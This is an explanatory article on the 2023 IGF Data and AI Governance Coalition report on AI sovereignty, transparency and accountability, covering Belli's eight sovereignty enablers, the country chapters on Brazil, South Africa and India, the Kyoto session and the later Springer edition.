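# "The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability": the 2023 Internet Governance Forum report edited by Luca Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar

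## What is the report, and who produced it?

*The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2023), edited by Luca Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar, is a collection of 22 chapters on the governance of artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on the Global South, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that have had little say in technology rules. The report covers what a country needs to develop and control AI systems (sovereignty), what the people who build or use them should disclose (transparency), and how those people should answer for the results (accountability). The Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DAIG) Coalition, a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), presented a preliminary version as its first annual report at the forum's meeting in Kyoto, Japan, in October 2023. Springer has since published a revised edition.

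### The forum and its coalitions

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that ended in Tunis in November 2005. The summit asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts could discuss internet policy as equals, and the forum first met in Athens the following year. It "does not adopt resolutions or create any binding treaties" (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), so its influence depends on what officials, firms and campaigners do with what they hear there. For almost twenty years the UN had to renew the forum's mandate. The General Assembly made it a permanent UN forum in December 2025, in *A/RES/80/173*, and welcomed the dynamic coalitions as part of the work that had developed around the annual meeting.

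A dynamic coalition is a standing group of participants who work on one issue between the yearly meetings of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). To found one, the organisers hold a meeting, then send the IGF Secretariat a statement with the reasons for the group, an action plan, a mailing list, a contact person and a list of representatives from at least three stakeholder groups. Once the Secretariat recognises a coalition, the guidelines on the IGF's *Dynamic Coalitions* page require it to keep its membership, mailing list and archives open, report on its activities every year, and reflect minority and dissenting views in its publications.

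*IGF Dynamic Coalitions* (2021), the Internet Governance Forum's history of the coalitions since 2006, reports that they draft their documents without the support that the Secretariat gives the forum's other working groups. It also reports that the IGF has historically left the coalitions' publications out of the official outcomes it prepares at the end of each yearly cycle.

The cover of the 2023 report carries the words "Official Outcome of the UN IGF Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance Coalition". It is the coalition's outcome, and the procedure did not require any government to negotiate or endorse the text. The opening pages include a disclaimer that the views belong to the authors and "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat", and a further notice applies the same disclaimer to the university that hosts the editors. Other bodies can still use coalition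 papers without government backing. An earlier coalition, on network neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), wrote a model framework that became an annex to an expert report for the Council of Europe.

### How the coalition began

The idea for the DAIG Coalition came up in April 2023 at the Data Governance School LatAm, a short course at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro. Participants agreed that there was no appropriate venue for discussing data and AI governance with a focus on Global South approaches, according to the coalition's account in the Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance 2023 Yearly Report* (2023). The Datasphere Initiative's *Data Governance School LatAm* (2024) describes the next year's course as three days in which data protection regulators,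 other officials, business representatives, activists and researchers were all both students and lecturers.

Belli recalled the book's origins at a session in Kyoto, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *DC-DAIG Can (generative) AI be compatible with Data Protection?* (2023). He said one of the main complaints at the school was that the Global South's ideas and concerns, and sometimes the solutions it had already found, were severely under-represented. The participants wanted to keep talking and bring in new voices, he said, and since many of them did research, they decided to write a book. They organised and printed it between the end of April and early October.

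The founders say this gap exists, but they give no count of who speaks in which forums to support the claim. It is still plausible. DAIG is the only one of the 23 active coalitions listed by the IGF with "artificial intelligence" in its name, and the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution asked for measures to make participation from developing countries, particularly African countries, more effective.

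The action plan of the Internet Governance Forum's Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG) was to study data policy and AI policy together and to connect the global forum with regional and local initiatives. The coalition's page names two global chairs, Belli and Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. It also names coordinators for Africa, Asia, South America and North America, with a European post still to fill. The thirty members listed include data protection officials from Brazil and Mexico, a Brazilian consumer association, and staff of Meta, Lenovo and the online retailer Mercado Livre. The coalition set out to speak for the Global South, but twenty-four of these initial members are from Latin America, including fifteen from Brazil, and only one is from Africa.

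### The editors

Belli is Professor of Digital Governance and Regulation at FGV Law School. He directs its Center for Technology and Society and heads CyberBRICS, a research project on digital policy in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He previously worked for the Council of Europe's internet governance unit. Besides co-editing the report, he co-chairs the coalition, moderated the Kyoto session, co-wrote the overview chapter and wrote the chapter on AI sovereignty to which two others respond.

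Gaspar came to AI from medicines policy. He earned a law degree at FGV in 2015 and a master's in public health in 2017, with research on how Brazil's policies on innovation, intellectual property and access to medicines interact. From 2013 to 2016 he was national coordinator of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a non-governmental organisation. When the report appeared, he was a researcher in the CyberBRICS project and a doctoral student in public policy at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The project's profile of him, CyberBRICS's *Walter B. Gaspar*, now lists him as manager. He co-edited the volume and co-wrote its overview chapter, but wrote no chapter alone. The Internet Governance Forum's programme page for the Kyoto session, *IGF 2023 DC-DAIG Can (generative) AI be compatible with Data Protection?* (2023), lists him as one of four organisers.

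Belli's chapter does, however, draw on Gaspar's earlier writing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça found that the national AI strategy Brazil adopted in 2021 was closer to a letter of intent. The strategy named no body to carry it out. The ministerial order that created it left the ministry to set up governance arrangements later, although the federal government's digital transformation system and its plan for connected devices each had a governance body from the start. The strategy also had no measurable targets, and some of its "strategic actions" were really aims, such as keeping technology specialists in Brazil, with no indication of how to achieve them.

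Their sharpest objection concerned policing. The strategy cited a study of facial recognition in Brazil but did not clearly report the study's finding that video surveillance has a limited effect on crime. It acknowledged the risk of discrimination but accepted the use of these systems and left the safeguards to other, unnamed "regulatory bodies". Belli cites the article when he criticizes the strategy for lacking strategic elements.

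He also cites *AI Regulation in Brazil*, a journal article that the two wrote with Yasmin Curzi. It examines the strategy together with the AI law then under discussion in Congress, and looks for lessons in other countries' experience. Gaspar has since returned to Brazilian policy using the report's vocabulary. In *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar (2024) ask whether the government's newer plan enables AI sovereignty.

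### The volume and its contributors

Nougrères, who wrote the preface, teaches law in Montevideo and has been the UN special rapporteur on privacy since August 2021, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. She also co-chairs the coalition, so her preface is not an outside endorsement. According to the preface, the coalition invited papers on transparency and accountability, and sovereignty was added as a "new concept", which is consistent with its taking up only the first of the book's five parts. Nougrères calls the European Union's AI Act a milestone, but relays concerns that its accountability requirements have limited application and that vested interests could influence evaluations. She also wants a "globally harmonized" AI landscape, which is somewhat at odds with the section on national self-determination that follows.

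| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framing the AI sovereignty debate | 1–4 | Overview; Belli's eight "enablers" of sovereignty, applied to Brazil; responses on South Africa and India |
| 2. What do AI transparency and AI accountability mean? | 5–8 | Models of regulation; AI supply chains; privacy principles for generative AI; guidelines for trustworthy AI |
| 3. Western perspectives | 9–12 | Accountability in the EU's AI Act; AI-generated inferences and trade secrets; corporate governance; military uses |
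| 4. Asian and African perspectives | 13–16 | Accountability in China; India's Digi Yatra airport project; responsible AI in India; standards for the "Majority World" |
| 5. Latin American perspectives | 17–22 | The public defender's office in Rio de Janeiro; regulatory sandboxes; a dataset of public algorithms in Colombia; three chapters in Spanish, on international transparency efforts, Argentine rules and neurotechnology |

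Thirty-three people wrote the chapters. Academics are the largest group, and they include established professors, such as Rolf Weber in Zurich, and many doctoral students. Several authors have worked as regulators. Thiago Moraes coordinates innovation and research at Brazil's data protection authority, and the three people who wrote the chapter on international efforts all worked at its Mexican counterpart. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a practising attorney, was a member of South Africa's Information Regulator until 2021. Giuseppe Cicu practises corporate law in Italy while studying for a doctorate. Liisa Janssens, who wrote on military AI, is a scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research.

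India is especially well represented, with five chapters by Indian authors. Staff of The Dialogue, an Indian think tank on technology policy, helped write at least two of them. Jameela Sahiba, who leads its work on emerging technology, co-wrote the guidelines for trustworthy AI and the chapter on responsible innovation in India. Her co-authors on the guidelines included Rama Vedashree, a former chief executive of the Data Security Council of India who had earlier worked for Microsoft.

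The book's coverage of Africa is weak. Its only chapter on an African country, South Africa, is in Part 1, although Part 4 has "African" in its title. Nougrères counts Nigeria among the countries analysed, but no chapter has Nigeria as its subject. Belli acknowledged to the audience in Kyoto that Africa was the one region the book still covered poorly, and he invited proposals for further chapters.

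The authors also represent a narrower mix of interests than the coalition's membership. None of the seven members listed under the private sector or the three listed under civil society wrote a chapter. Ties to the host institution are common as well. Apart from the editors, at least four contributors had held a visiting post or fellowship at FGV or in the CyberBRICS project: Ian Brown, Smriti Parsheera, Wayne Wei Wang and Snail ka Mtuze. Snail ka Mtuze's tie has some bearing on the argument because he co-wrote one of the two responses to Belli's framework.

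### The editors' thesis

Belli and Gaspar assume that AI can transform societies, economies and democracies, and that existing legal and policy frameworks offer ways to direct its development. But they consider transparency, accountability and sovereignty "vaguely defined", with meanings that shift from one policy debate to the next, and say these concepts "need clear specification and experimentation" before anyone can apply them usefully. They describe most of the contributions as exploratory.

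If a law requires a ministry to be "transparent" about software that screens benefit claims, without defining the term, the ministry might publish the source code, the supplier's contract, or a notice that the software is in use, and could claim to have complied in each case. The contributors respond to this problem in different ways. Parsheera divides transparency into policy, technical and operational layers, each with its own disclosures. Weber argues that transparency and accountability are insufficient even when properly understood, and that auditability and observability are also needed.

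The editors ask for both specification and experimentation, but the book contains much more specification. Belli breaks sovereignty down into eight conditions, and the chapters on South Africa and India apply his list to those countries. Pedro Braga and Christian Perrone describe an AI system developed in a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new technology, at Rio de Janeiro's public defender's office. Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena explain how they and their colleagues assembled a dataset of automated decision-making systems in the Colombian public sector, and what difficulties they met. Most of the other contributors work from laws, strategies and principles.

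The editors also don't choose among the definitions in the book. They wanted "a diverse set of views", and their overview summarises each chapter without trying to reconcile them. The only term defined in the overview is sovereignty, and the definition is Belli's. This approach suits a coalition whose rules require it to record dissent, but a legislator looking for a definition of accountability to put into a bill would find several and no advice on which to use.

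## How does the report define AI sovereignty and apply it to Brazil, South Africa and India?

In his chapter's abstract, Belli defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control, agency and ultimately self-determination over them. In his introduction, he gives a shorter version, the capacity to "understand, develop and regulate AI systems", and calls sovereignty essential for retaining control.

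The two wordings can lead to different judgments about a country's AI sovereignty. For example, a country that buys all its AI abroad but supervises it strictly lacks the control that the abstract makes part of sovereignty, yet it has one of the three capacities in the introduction. Belli does not comment on the change. In the pre-print of the revised Springer edition, Belli and Gaspar use the shorter wording throughout Belli's chapter, but they still quote the older one as well in the overview.

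### Self-determination without autarky

Belli bases AI sovereignty on the right to self-determination. In a footnote, he cites the UN Charter and the two international human rights covenants, under which peoples may freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. He reads this as including the freedom to choose, develop and adopt digital technologies. He also cites "informational self-determination", a right over one's own personal data that a German court recognised in a 1983 census case. These rights belong to peoples and individuals, but his definition concerns a country's capacity. He does not explain how to tell whether a government with control over AI is using it on its people's behalf.

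Belli wants countries to avoid "digital colonialism". Writers who use the term hold that dependence on foreign technology and the extraction of data reproduce colonial relations. Belli expects a country that uses only foreign AI systems to become a "digital colony". He also supports autonomy for reasons that don't depend on this view, arguing that a country with its own capabilities can better withstand foreign sanctions, foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them, and broken supply chains.

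He aims for a "sufficient level of strategic autonomy", in which a country uses several suppliers, understands the systems it runs, builds some of its own and regulates them effectively. He says he is not advocating autarky, and he accepts the benefits of digital trade and cooperation. In the pre-print he adds that the idea of digital sovereignty can have authoritarian and protectionist connotations, and that he means it in a positive sense.

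### The eight enablers

Belli's main complaint is that governments are busy regulating AI while ignoring the other things they need. He lists eight conditions, the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE). Three of them are infrastructure:

- computing capacity, which includes chips, servers and data centres
- "meaningful" connectivity, or internet access that is reliable, affordable and available to everyone
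- a stable supply of electricity

Digital literacy covers the specialists who build AI and the public who use it. The other four enablers depend more on law and institutions. Data governance is control over how organisations collect, store, process and export data. Algorithmic governance includes developing software, regulating it, and regulators' own use of algorithms. Cybersecurity protects AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The last enabler is a regulatory framework for AI.

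Belli calls these eight elements the AI Sovereignty Stack because he sees them as layers that depend on each other. He wants the authorities in charge of each layer to share information and work with the regulators of competition, consumer protection, finance, energy and telecoms.

The table shows what the three country chapters reported in 2023. Belli covers Brazil, Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze cover South Africa, and Joshi covers India.

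| Enabler | Brazil | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Modern data protection law; enforcement at an early stage | Active data protection regulator; draft data and cloud policy | Data protection law of August 2023, with an exemption for publicly available data |
| Algorithmic governance | Reversal of open-source policy in 2016 | Support for local software development | Mostly voluntary ethics principles |
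| Computing capacity | Renewed support for chip production | Plan for a national computing centre | Incentives for data centres; chip production a recent priority |
| Connectivity | Connected population doubled in ten years; most rely on a few apps | 43.48 million of 60.14 million people online | About 846 million broadband subscribers; five providers have 98.37% |
| Electrical power | Largely renewable; drought can raise costs | Daily power cuts | Concerns about stability |
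| Digital literacy | New national policy, focused on the young | Robotics and AI pilot in primary schools | Not covered |
| Cybersecurity | Rules for some sectors; no general law or agency | Cybercrime law; no national strategy | Not covered |
| Regulation | AI bill before Congress | No AI law or official policy | Proposal for an independent regulator |

### Brazil

Belli considers Brazil one of the best-placed countries to power AI, since renewable sources, especially hydropower, meet 70 to 80% of its annual energy needs. He is more critical of its software policy. In 2003 President Lula's first administration promoted free and open-source software as a goal of national development, which reduced dependence on foreign producers and built up local knowledge. The Temer administration reversed the policy in 2016, and public bodies turned mainly to foreign providers. He also thinks Brazil did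 too little to create demand for domestic software, whereas China created it through public procurement, India through shared digital infrastructure, and South Korea through training programmes in the late 1990s.

He argues that more computing power would not be enough if the services running on it ignore national law. Two large US companies supply online education platforms across Brazil without mentioning how they comply with its data protection law, which has been fully in force since 2021. He also criticises officials for treating digital literacy as a priority only for new generations of students, although adults never received this education and AI is likely to affect their jobs.

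Mobile phone plans are Belli's clearest example of how a problem with one enabler affects the others. Under "zero-rating" plans, the operator does not charge for the data that a few selected apps use. He reports that more than 70% of connected Brazilians, and around 85% of those on lower incomes, mainly have access to these apps. The apps are typically the dominant social media platforms, so people spend their time there and a few foreign companies collect their personal data. A Brazilian firm with a competing service has trouble attracting users because its app uses up their data allowance, and without users it cannot collect the data to train its own AI models. The pricing of mobile data thus weakens both data governance and the domestic software industry, and an AI law alone would probably not fix that.

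The 70% figure may not apply to all Brazilians. Belli's source is a 2021 study by the consumer association Idec that, according to its title, covers only social classes C, D and E, the middle and lower end of Brazil's scale. The argument also applies better to recommendation and credit-scoring systems, which learn from records of people's behaviour, than to language models, which developers train largely on web text that zero-rating does not make inaccessible.

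Belli welcomed Brazil's AI bill, number 2338/2023, but warned that the law could be highly ineffective unless someone was responsible for specifying the terms it left flexible, such as transparency and risk management. Brazil had already given a new regulator that responsibility when it passed its data protection law, and Belli described the result as "ineffective by design".

The bill had not become law by October 2026. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, with rules that vary by level of risk (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that deputies were still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi reported that the vote had been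 postponed until after the elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The government has been quicker to plan investment. Its 2024 AI plan includes about US$4 billion, mainly for computing capacity, domestic models and education, according to the pre-print by Belli and Gaspar.

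### South Africa

Melody Musoni, a policy officer at the European Centre for Development Policy Management, wrote the South African chapter with Snail ka Mtuze. They conclude that Belli's framework "applies squarely" to the country. Most of the chapter surveys laws and plans, and several of the plans depend on things that South Africa does not yet have. For example, the government wants to build a computing and data centre to serve public bodies, universities, civil society and local businesses. The centre would need reliable power, good internet connections and enough resources, and Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze say the country is struggling with all three. At the time, the ageing grid of Eskom, the power utility, was causing daily power cuts across the country, which also reduced the hours in which people could use AI tools.

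At the beginning of 2023, 43.48 million of South Africa's 60.14 million people, or about 72%, were active internet users. The chapter also cites a 2021 estimate that 42% of the population could not afford access. These figures come from different sources and years, but they suggest that many people counted as users can afford very little time online.

The authors list zero-rated government websites among the measures that have made access cheaper, while Belli blames zero-rating for Brazil's dependence on foreign platforms. Both can be right, because a free government website does not send people's data to a foreign social network. A government that counted all zero-rating as a gain for connectivity, or all of it as a loss, would miss this difference.

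The draft National Data and Cloud Policy, published in 2021, would let citizens use government data for economic purposes and give the state access to critical data held by companies. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze see "a glimmer of hope" in it that South Africa can avoid digital colonialism. They also report criticism that the draft was vague and overstated the benefits of keeping data in the country. They expected the revised version to focus on regulating foreign-owned infrastructure, rather than replacing it with locally owned infrastructure as earlier planned. They mention a more basic difficulty in a footnote, which is that some AI companies have no legal presence in South Africa, making it hard for the state to tell them how to process data.

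Enforcement within South Africa looks better. The country's Information Regulator has issued notices against the police, a pharmacy chain and the justice department, which houses the regulator.

Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze add two conditions to Belli's eight:

- **Interoperable digital public infrastructure.** Shared digital systems must be able to exchange data, or developers will find it hard to build and use AI tools. The authors count foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications, as part of this infrastructure.
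- **A market for AI products.** A country will find it difficult to invest in research and development if nobody buys the results. They believe South Africa has untapped markets both at home and abroad.

The condition about markets fills a gap in Belli's list, which mostly covers what a country needs to produce AI. He discusses demand only briefly, in connection with software. A country could build data centres and train engineers but still lose the engineers because no local company or ministry wants their work.

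In 2023 South Africa had no law or official policy on the ethical use of AI, and the authors recommended a national strategy. The communications department published a framework for a national AI policy in August 2024.

### India and Joshi's objection

Divij Joshi, a lawyer and doctoral researcher at University College London, calls Belli's framework "pragmatic and useful" and asks whether its enablers are "necessary and sufficient" indicators of sovereignty. India is a useful test case because its governments have pursued several of them. Mobile internet coverage has improved significantly, India adopted strong network neutrality rules in 2017, and several states offer subsidies or tax incentives for data centres. Chip production has become a focus of industrial policy again, two decades after the domestic industry collapsed.

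But a few companies dominate the infrastructure. At the end of March 2023, five providers had 98.37% of India's broadband subscribers, and the largest, Reliance Jio, had around 439 million, more than half of the total. Joshi warns that this concentration and the lack of public alternatives can harm strategic autonomy. Jio is an Indian company, so replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones would not solve the problem.

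Joshi has a similar worry about data. Belli wants countries to be able to use personal data as a national asset. In India, several policy documents already treat data as the "oil" for AI, and public programmes in health and finance aim to open up records for reuse. Joshi objects that people get no say in how others collect and use their data, and that the proposals include no way to audit datasets for bias. He would restrict access to specific purposes and minimise the intrusion on privacy. He also thinks policymakers appear to condone the scraping of personal information from the web, because the 2023 data protection law exempts publicly available data.

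He objects more broadly that national autonomy is necessary but may not be enough to protect what AI threatens. He argues that debates about digital sovereignty in India, Brazil and elsewhere focus on national security and domestic industry and pay little attention to democracy, trust and participation. A country could have its own chips, data centres and language models while its companies paid data labellers very little and its officials used AI to make decisions about people who had no part in designing it. That country would do well on Belli's eight enablers, but the labellers and the people affected by those decisions might be no better off.

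Joshi would like an "AI stack" that also covers fair labour practices and the needs of the communities involved in making and using AI. He also wants countries to cooperate to reduce the power of large technology companies. His model is indigenous data sovereignty, frameworks that account for the power imbalances in both state and private data projects. He raises these ideas as questions in a short chapter and doesn't propose specific policies. For example, he doesn't say what labour standards a government should set or who would speak for an affected community.

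In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which includes a shared pool of AI processors for startups and researchers. The mission partly provides the public alternatives that Joshi found lacking, but it does not address his concerns about labour and participation.

In their overview chapter, Belli and Gaspar respond briefly to the criticism. They say both country chapters show how the framework can help to analyse past and future policy, and that both highlight "the need for further work" on market concentration, labour practices and community needs. However, only Joshi discusses labour practices. The pre-print repeats the response and adds advice that governments regulate computing infrastructure to avoid concentration, but labour practices are still not among the eight enablers.

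### Can a government use the framework to set priorities?

The framework would do little to help a low-income country choose between a more reliable power grid, a national computing centre and a training programme for teachers if it could afford only one. Belli assigns no weights to the enablers, and in the pre-print Belli and Gaspar call them "all equally important", warning that neglecting even one can create vulnerabilities in the whole stack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the enablers depend on each other. A computing centre is useless without electricity, but electricity is valuable even without a computing centre, so the grid should usually come first.

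The framework also sets no thresholds. Belli describes Brazil's enforcement of data protection as "embryonic" and its data security as "patchy", but he does not say what level would be good enough, or how much autonomy is "sufficient". Two analysts could therefore apply the framework to the same country and reach different conclusions. A simple score would also be misleading, because the categories overlap. Brazil's data protection law comes up under data governance, computing capacity and cybersecurity, so it could be counted three times.

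The South African chapter comes closest to giving an order of priorities. Musoni recommends that countries strengthen their existing data rules before adopting AI-specific laws, and use regulatory sandboxes to test what works. This advice covers only the legal enablers, but a ministry could act on it.

Belli calls the full stack an "ideal goal" and admits that it may not be feasible for every country. He suggests that countries with fewer resources use open software to avoid the cost of depending on foreign products. He also suggests that they agree on common data rules with their neighbours, so that their developers can draw on more data than any one country has. Both options are cheaper than building a chip industry, but neither would provide the electricity or the computers.

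## How was the report received in Kyoto, and what happened to it afterwards?

The DAIG Coalition presented the report on 10 October 2023 in a 90-minute session, *Can (generative) AI be compatible with Data Protection?* (IGF, 2023). Belli moderated and gave a short introduction, and twelve speakers followed. The programme set aside half an hour for the audience, split between two breaks for questions and an open debate at the end. The session started late, and the debate never took place. According to the IGF captions, which are garbled in places and do not name every speaker, Belli closed by offering free copies to the first people to come forward and inviting everyone to give feedback over a drink.

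Belli spent most of his introduction on sovereignty. He presented digital sovereignty as a right of states, communities and individuals to understand, develop and regulate technology, though he said many people associate it with control or protectionism. He named the eight enablers and argued that governments overlook most of the issues if they consider only risks when regulating AI.

Belli later raised a difficulty for his own framework. He said that three companies had almost 70% of the cloud computing market, and that a reliable alternative would take at least ten years of investment. No government stays in office that long, so the politicians who paid for a national alternative would probably leave office before it worked. Belli did not say how to get around this.

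He admitted that the book covered Africa poorly and asked for comments on the preliminary version through an online form. He also said the coalition planned a webinar where every contributor could present.

Two speakers gave examples of the problems generative AI raises for data protection law. Gbenga Sesan, who runs the Nigerian organisation Paradigm Initiative, had received an article about himself that began accurately but then credited him with a master's degree from a school he had never attended. He wanted to know whom people should contact when a system makes such errors. Camila Leite of the consumer association Idec described how Belli had petitioned Brazil's data protection authority about ChatGPT, asking, among other things, who controlled the data and what criteria were used to produce the automated answers. Leite said the authority had not taken the petition forward, although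 it was consulting the public on a regulatory sandbox for AI.

Belli said that data protection laws use flexible words such as "adequate" and "reasonable", and that companies choose their own meaning if the regulator does not define them. On this account, Brazil's problem was more that its regulator had not specified what the law required than that it lacked a law.

### What the audience asked

The captions record five contributions from the audience. Someone from a human rights organisation asked whether any framework had worked in practice. Another participant, apparently a co-author of the chapter on privacy and generative AI, described a list of privacy principles and a plan to test them on about 50 use cases.

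A third participant made the most substantial challenge, which concerned purpose limitation, the data protection rule that normally requires an organisation to specify why it is processing personal data. The developer of a general-purpose system cannot list all the system's future uses, and so cannot easily say which data are necessary. The participant added that such systems are hard to explain because they follow no logic that a person could state, and that companies increasingly profile people with non-personal data, which data protection laws generally do not cover.

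Musoni replied that the principles in South African law apply to AI in theory but are hard to apply in practice, since regulators may lack the technical expertise. She admitted to having more questions than answers. Armando Manzueta, a digital transformation official from the Dominican Republic, stressed the need for well-collected data. The objection went unanswered because neither explained how a developer could specify a purpose in advance.

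An online participant asked about the prospects for managing AI risks internationally while the leading AI powers compete, and about the IGF's role. The moderator expected an international regime to need seven to ten years to become even slightly meaningful, and suggested that some technology executives advocate one because it would take so long. He then passed the question to Michael Karanicolas, whose chapter argues that wealthy countries dominate AI standard-setting, but nobody said what the IGF should do.

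The last question came from a physicist working in Washington. He raised the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries, but thought the EU's AI Act had a more basic problem because its drafters had not settled what AI was. He asked how lawmakers could pursue broad goals when the technology would be outdated in 18 months. The moderator promised an answer after the remaining presentations, but the session ran out of time.

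None of the five disputed the sovereignty framework or asked about it. This is weak evidence that they agreed with it, because the session's title pointed people towards data protection and most of them had probably not read the book. Musoni spoke in support of the framework, but Joshi, who wrote the volume's main criticism of it, was not among the speakers. At another session at the 2023 forum, researchers presented a study of how Brazilians talk about digital sovereignty. Audience members questioned whether the expression made sense at all and worried about how competing definitions could affect the way the internet operates, according to IGF's *Digital sovereignty in Brazil* (2023).

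### The organisers' account

The official session report is more favourable than the captions. One of its two "key takeaways" is that the coalition "has proved to be one of the few venues" with a strong focus on AI in the Global South. This was the coalition's first IGF meeting, and its founders had already said they created it because such venues were lacking. The rapporteur, Shilpa Jaswant, was one of the session's organisers and its online moderator.

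The IGF session report is also a poor record of what people said. Its summaries of what four of the contributors said repeat the book overview's descriptions of their chapters almost word for word. It records only two audience questions, on privacy principles and on non-personal data, and leaves out the exchanges about an international regime and the EU's influence. The coalition's 2023 report to the Internet Governance Forum included the same two questions in its plans for the following year. The coalition did act on its own criticism, though, by promising in the session report to seek more participation from African countries.

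### What changed in the final edition

Belli announced the Springer book by email on 6 February 2026, and De Silva-Mitchell forwarded the email to another of the forum's coalitions (*New Book*, 2026). An Australian bookseller listed the hardback by Belli and Gaspar at $659.97. The free pre-print is therefore important, because the book is about countries with limited resources. The table compares that pre-print with the Kyoto version.

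| | 2023 report | Pre-print of the final edition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chapters | 22 | 24, including a conclusion |
| Africa | One chapter, on South Africa | Second chapter, by Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, on regulation across the continent |
| EU AI Act | One chapter, on accountability | Second chapter, by Yves Poullet, on the law's making and content |
| Corporate governance | Chapter by Giuseppe Cicu | None |
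| International efforts, Argentina, neurotechnology | In Spanish | In English |
| First two enablers | Data governance; algorithmic governance | Data; algorithmic models |

Effoduh's chapter responds most directly to the gap that Belli had admitted. Effoduh, a law professor in Toronto, uses Lawrence Lessig's theory that law, social norms, markets and the design of technology all regulate behaviour. In his account, African governments mostly rely on general laws, such as Nigeria's and Kenya's data protection acts, which were not written for AI but cover AI systems that handle personal data. Rwanda uses its national policy to try to shape how developers design AI, and it offers incentives to AI companies that set up there. Nigeria has a ₦100 million fund for AI startups in partnership with Google.

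The Nigerian fund would be hard to classify in Belli's framework. It supports domestic companies, which he wants, but Google, a large foreign technology company, helps provide that support. The fund's conditions, such as any requirement that startups use Google's cloud, would determine whether it reduces dependence.

Effoduh criticizes policymakers who apply existing rules to AI without considering what is different about it. He also reports that Africans often distrust regulators and see efforts to regulate new technology as thinly disguised attempts to suppress free speech. This distrust is a problem for any theory of sovereignty that gives the state more control, including Belli's. The chapter improves the book's coverage, but the book still has only two chapters on Africa, compared with five by Indian authors.

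Poullet, an emeritus professor at Namur in Belgium, examines the EU's search for a "third way" in AI policy and connects it to European sovereignty. His chapter provides the background to the AI Act that the 2023 report lacked.

Cicu's chapter is missing from the pre-print, and the editors do not explain why. He had presented it in Kyoto, where he proposed that companies bring AI under human control in seven steps and set up a committee to act as an intermediary between an AI system's output and the people it affects. The preface, which keeps its October 2023 date, still describes the chapter, and Belli's email lists corporate governance among the book's topics.

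Other changes are inconsistent. The overview renames digital literacy "capacity building" and calls the last enabler "AI-related risks", but Belli's own chapter keeps headings for a digitally literate population and an appropriate regulatory framework. The South African chapter still uses the 2023 names for data and algorithms. "AI-related risks" is also an unfortunate label for an enabler, since a framework for managing risks helps a country and the risks don't. The chapter on accountability in China has a new title and follows successive versions of a model AI law drafted by Chinese scholars, but the overview still uses the old title.

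The new conclusion proposes that governments, companies, researchers and civil society work together on AI governance. It acknowledges that their interests conflict, that no global framework for cooperation exists, and that the success of the UN's advisory body on AI is "far from guaranteed". Its most specific suggestion is to use technical standards to translate legal principles into requirements that developers can follow. But Karanicolas argues in the same volume that the people who negotiate standards tend to come from wealthier countries. The conclusion also calls for marginalised groups to take part and notes that this requires funding, but doesn't specify who should provide it.

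### Did the editors incorporate all the comments?

Belli and Gaspar write that "all comments have been incorporated" in the final version. Some changes match comments people made in Kyoto. Effoduh's chapter covers Africa and discusses the difficulty of defining AI, which the physicist had complained about. The overview's first enabler now refers to "personal and non-personal data", and the conclusion addresses the lack of an international framework.

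These matches do not show that the comments caused the changes. The overview does not list the comments, name the people who made them or describe how the editors responded, so an outsider cannot check the claim. The claim is also hard to take literally, because comments on a book like this are bound to conflict. Joshi's objection about labour and participation led to no additions to the list of enablers.

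### Did Belli coin "AI sovereignty"?

According to the final edition, Belli coined the concept in 2023. He had already presented it that May in *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil* (Belli, 2023), a paper for a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace conference in Buenos Aires. In it, he set out the enablers and predicted that AI sovereignty would become more relevant and strategic.

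Belli's earlier wording was more modest, however. In the 2023 report, he defined AI sovereignty but called it "not a universally defined concept", which suggests that the term was already in use without an agreed meaning. In the pre-print, he changed the phrase to "a new and not universally defined concept". In a Portuguese paper (Belli, 2024), he states only that he first presented the concept at the Carnegie conference.

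To show that Belli coined the term "AI sovereignty", the editors would need to show that nobody had used it before May 2023, but they cite only Belli himself. The phrase is also obvious, because writers had been discussing digital sovereignty for years and needed only to replace "digital" with "AI". It is safer to credit him with his definition and his list of eight enablers.

### Nvidia and Oracle

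The editors say the term "rapidly became fashionable" in US industry after Belli's presentations. They accuse AI companies of co-opting it to sell products, and name Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most AI, and Oracle, a cloud computing company. In their view, both companies in effect tell governments that they can become sovereign by buying the companies' products.

Oracle's wording, as the editors quote it, fits the charge. Oracle says customers can "achieve AI sovereignty with increased control over where you run your AI workloads" by using its AI and cloud services. A government that did so might gain some control over where its data are stored, but it would depend on Oracle for the service.

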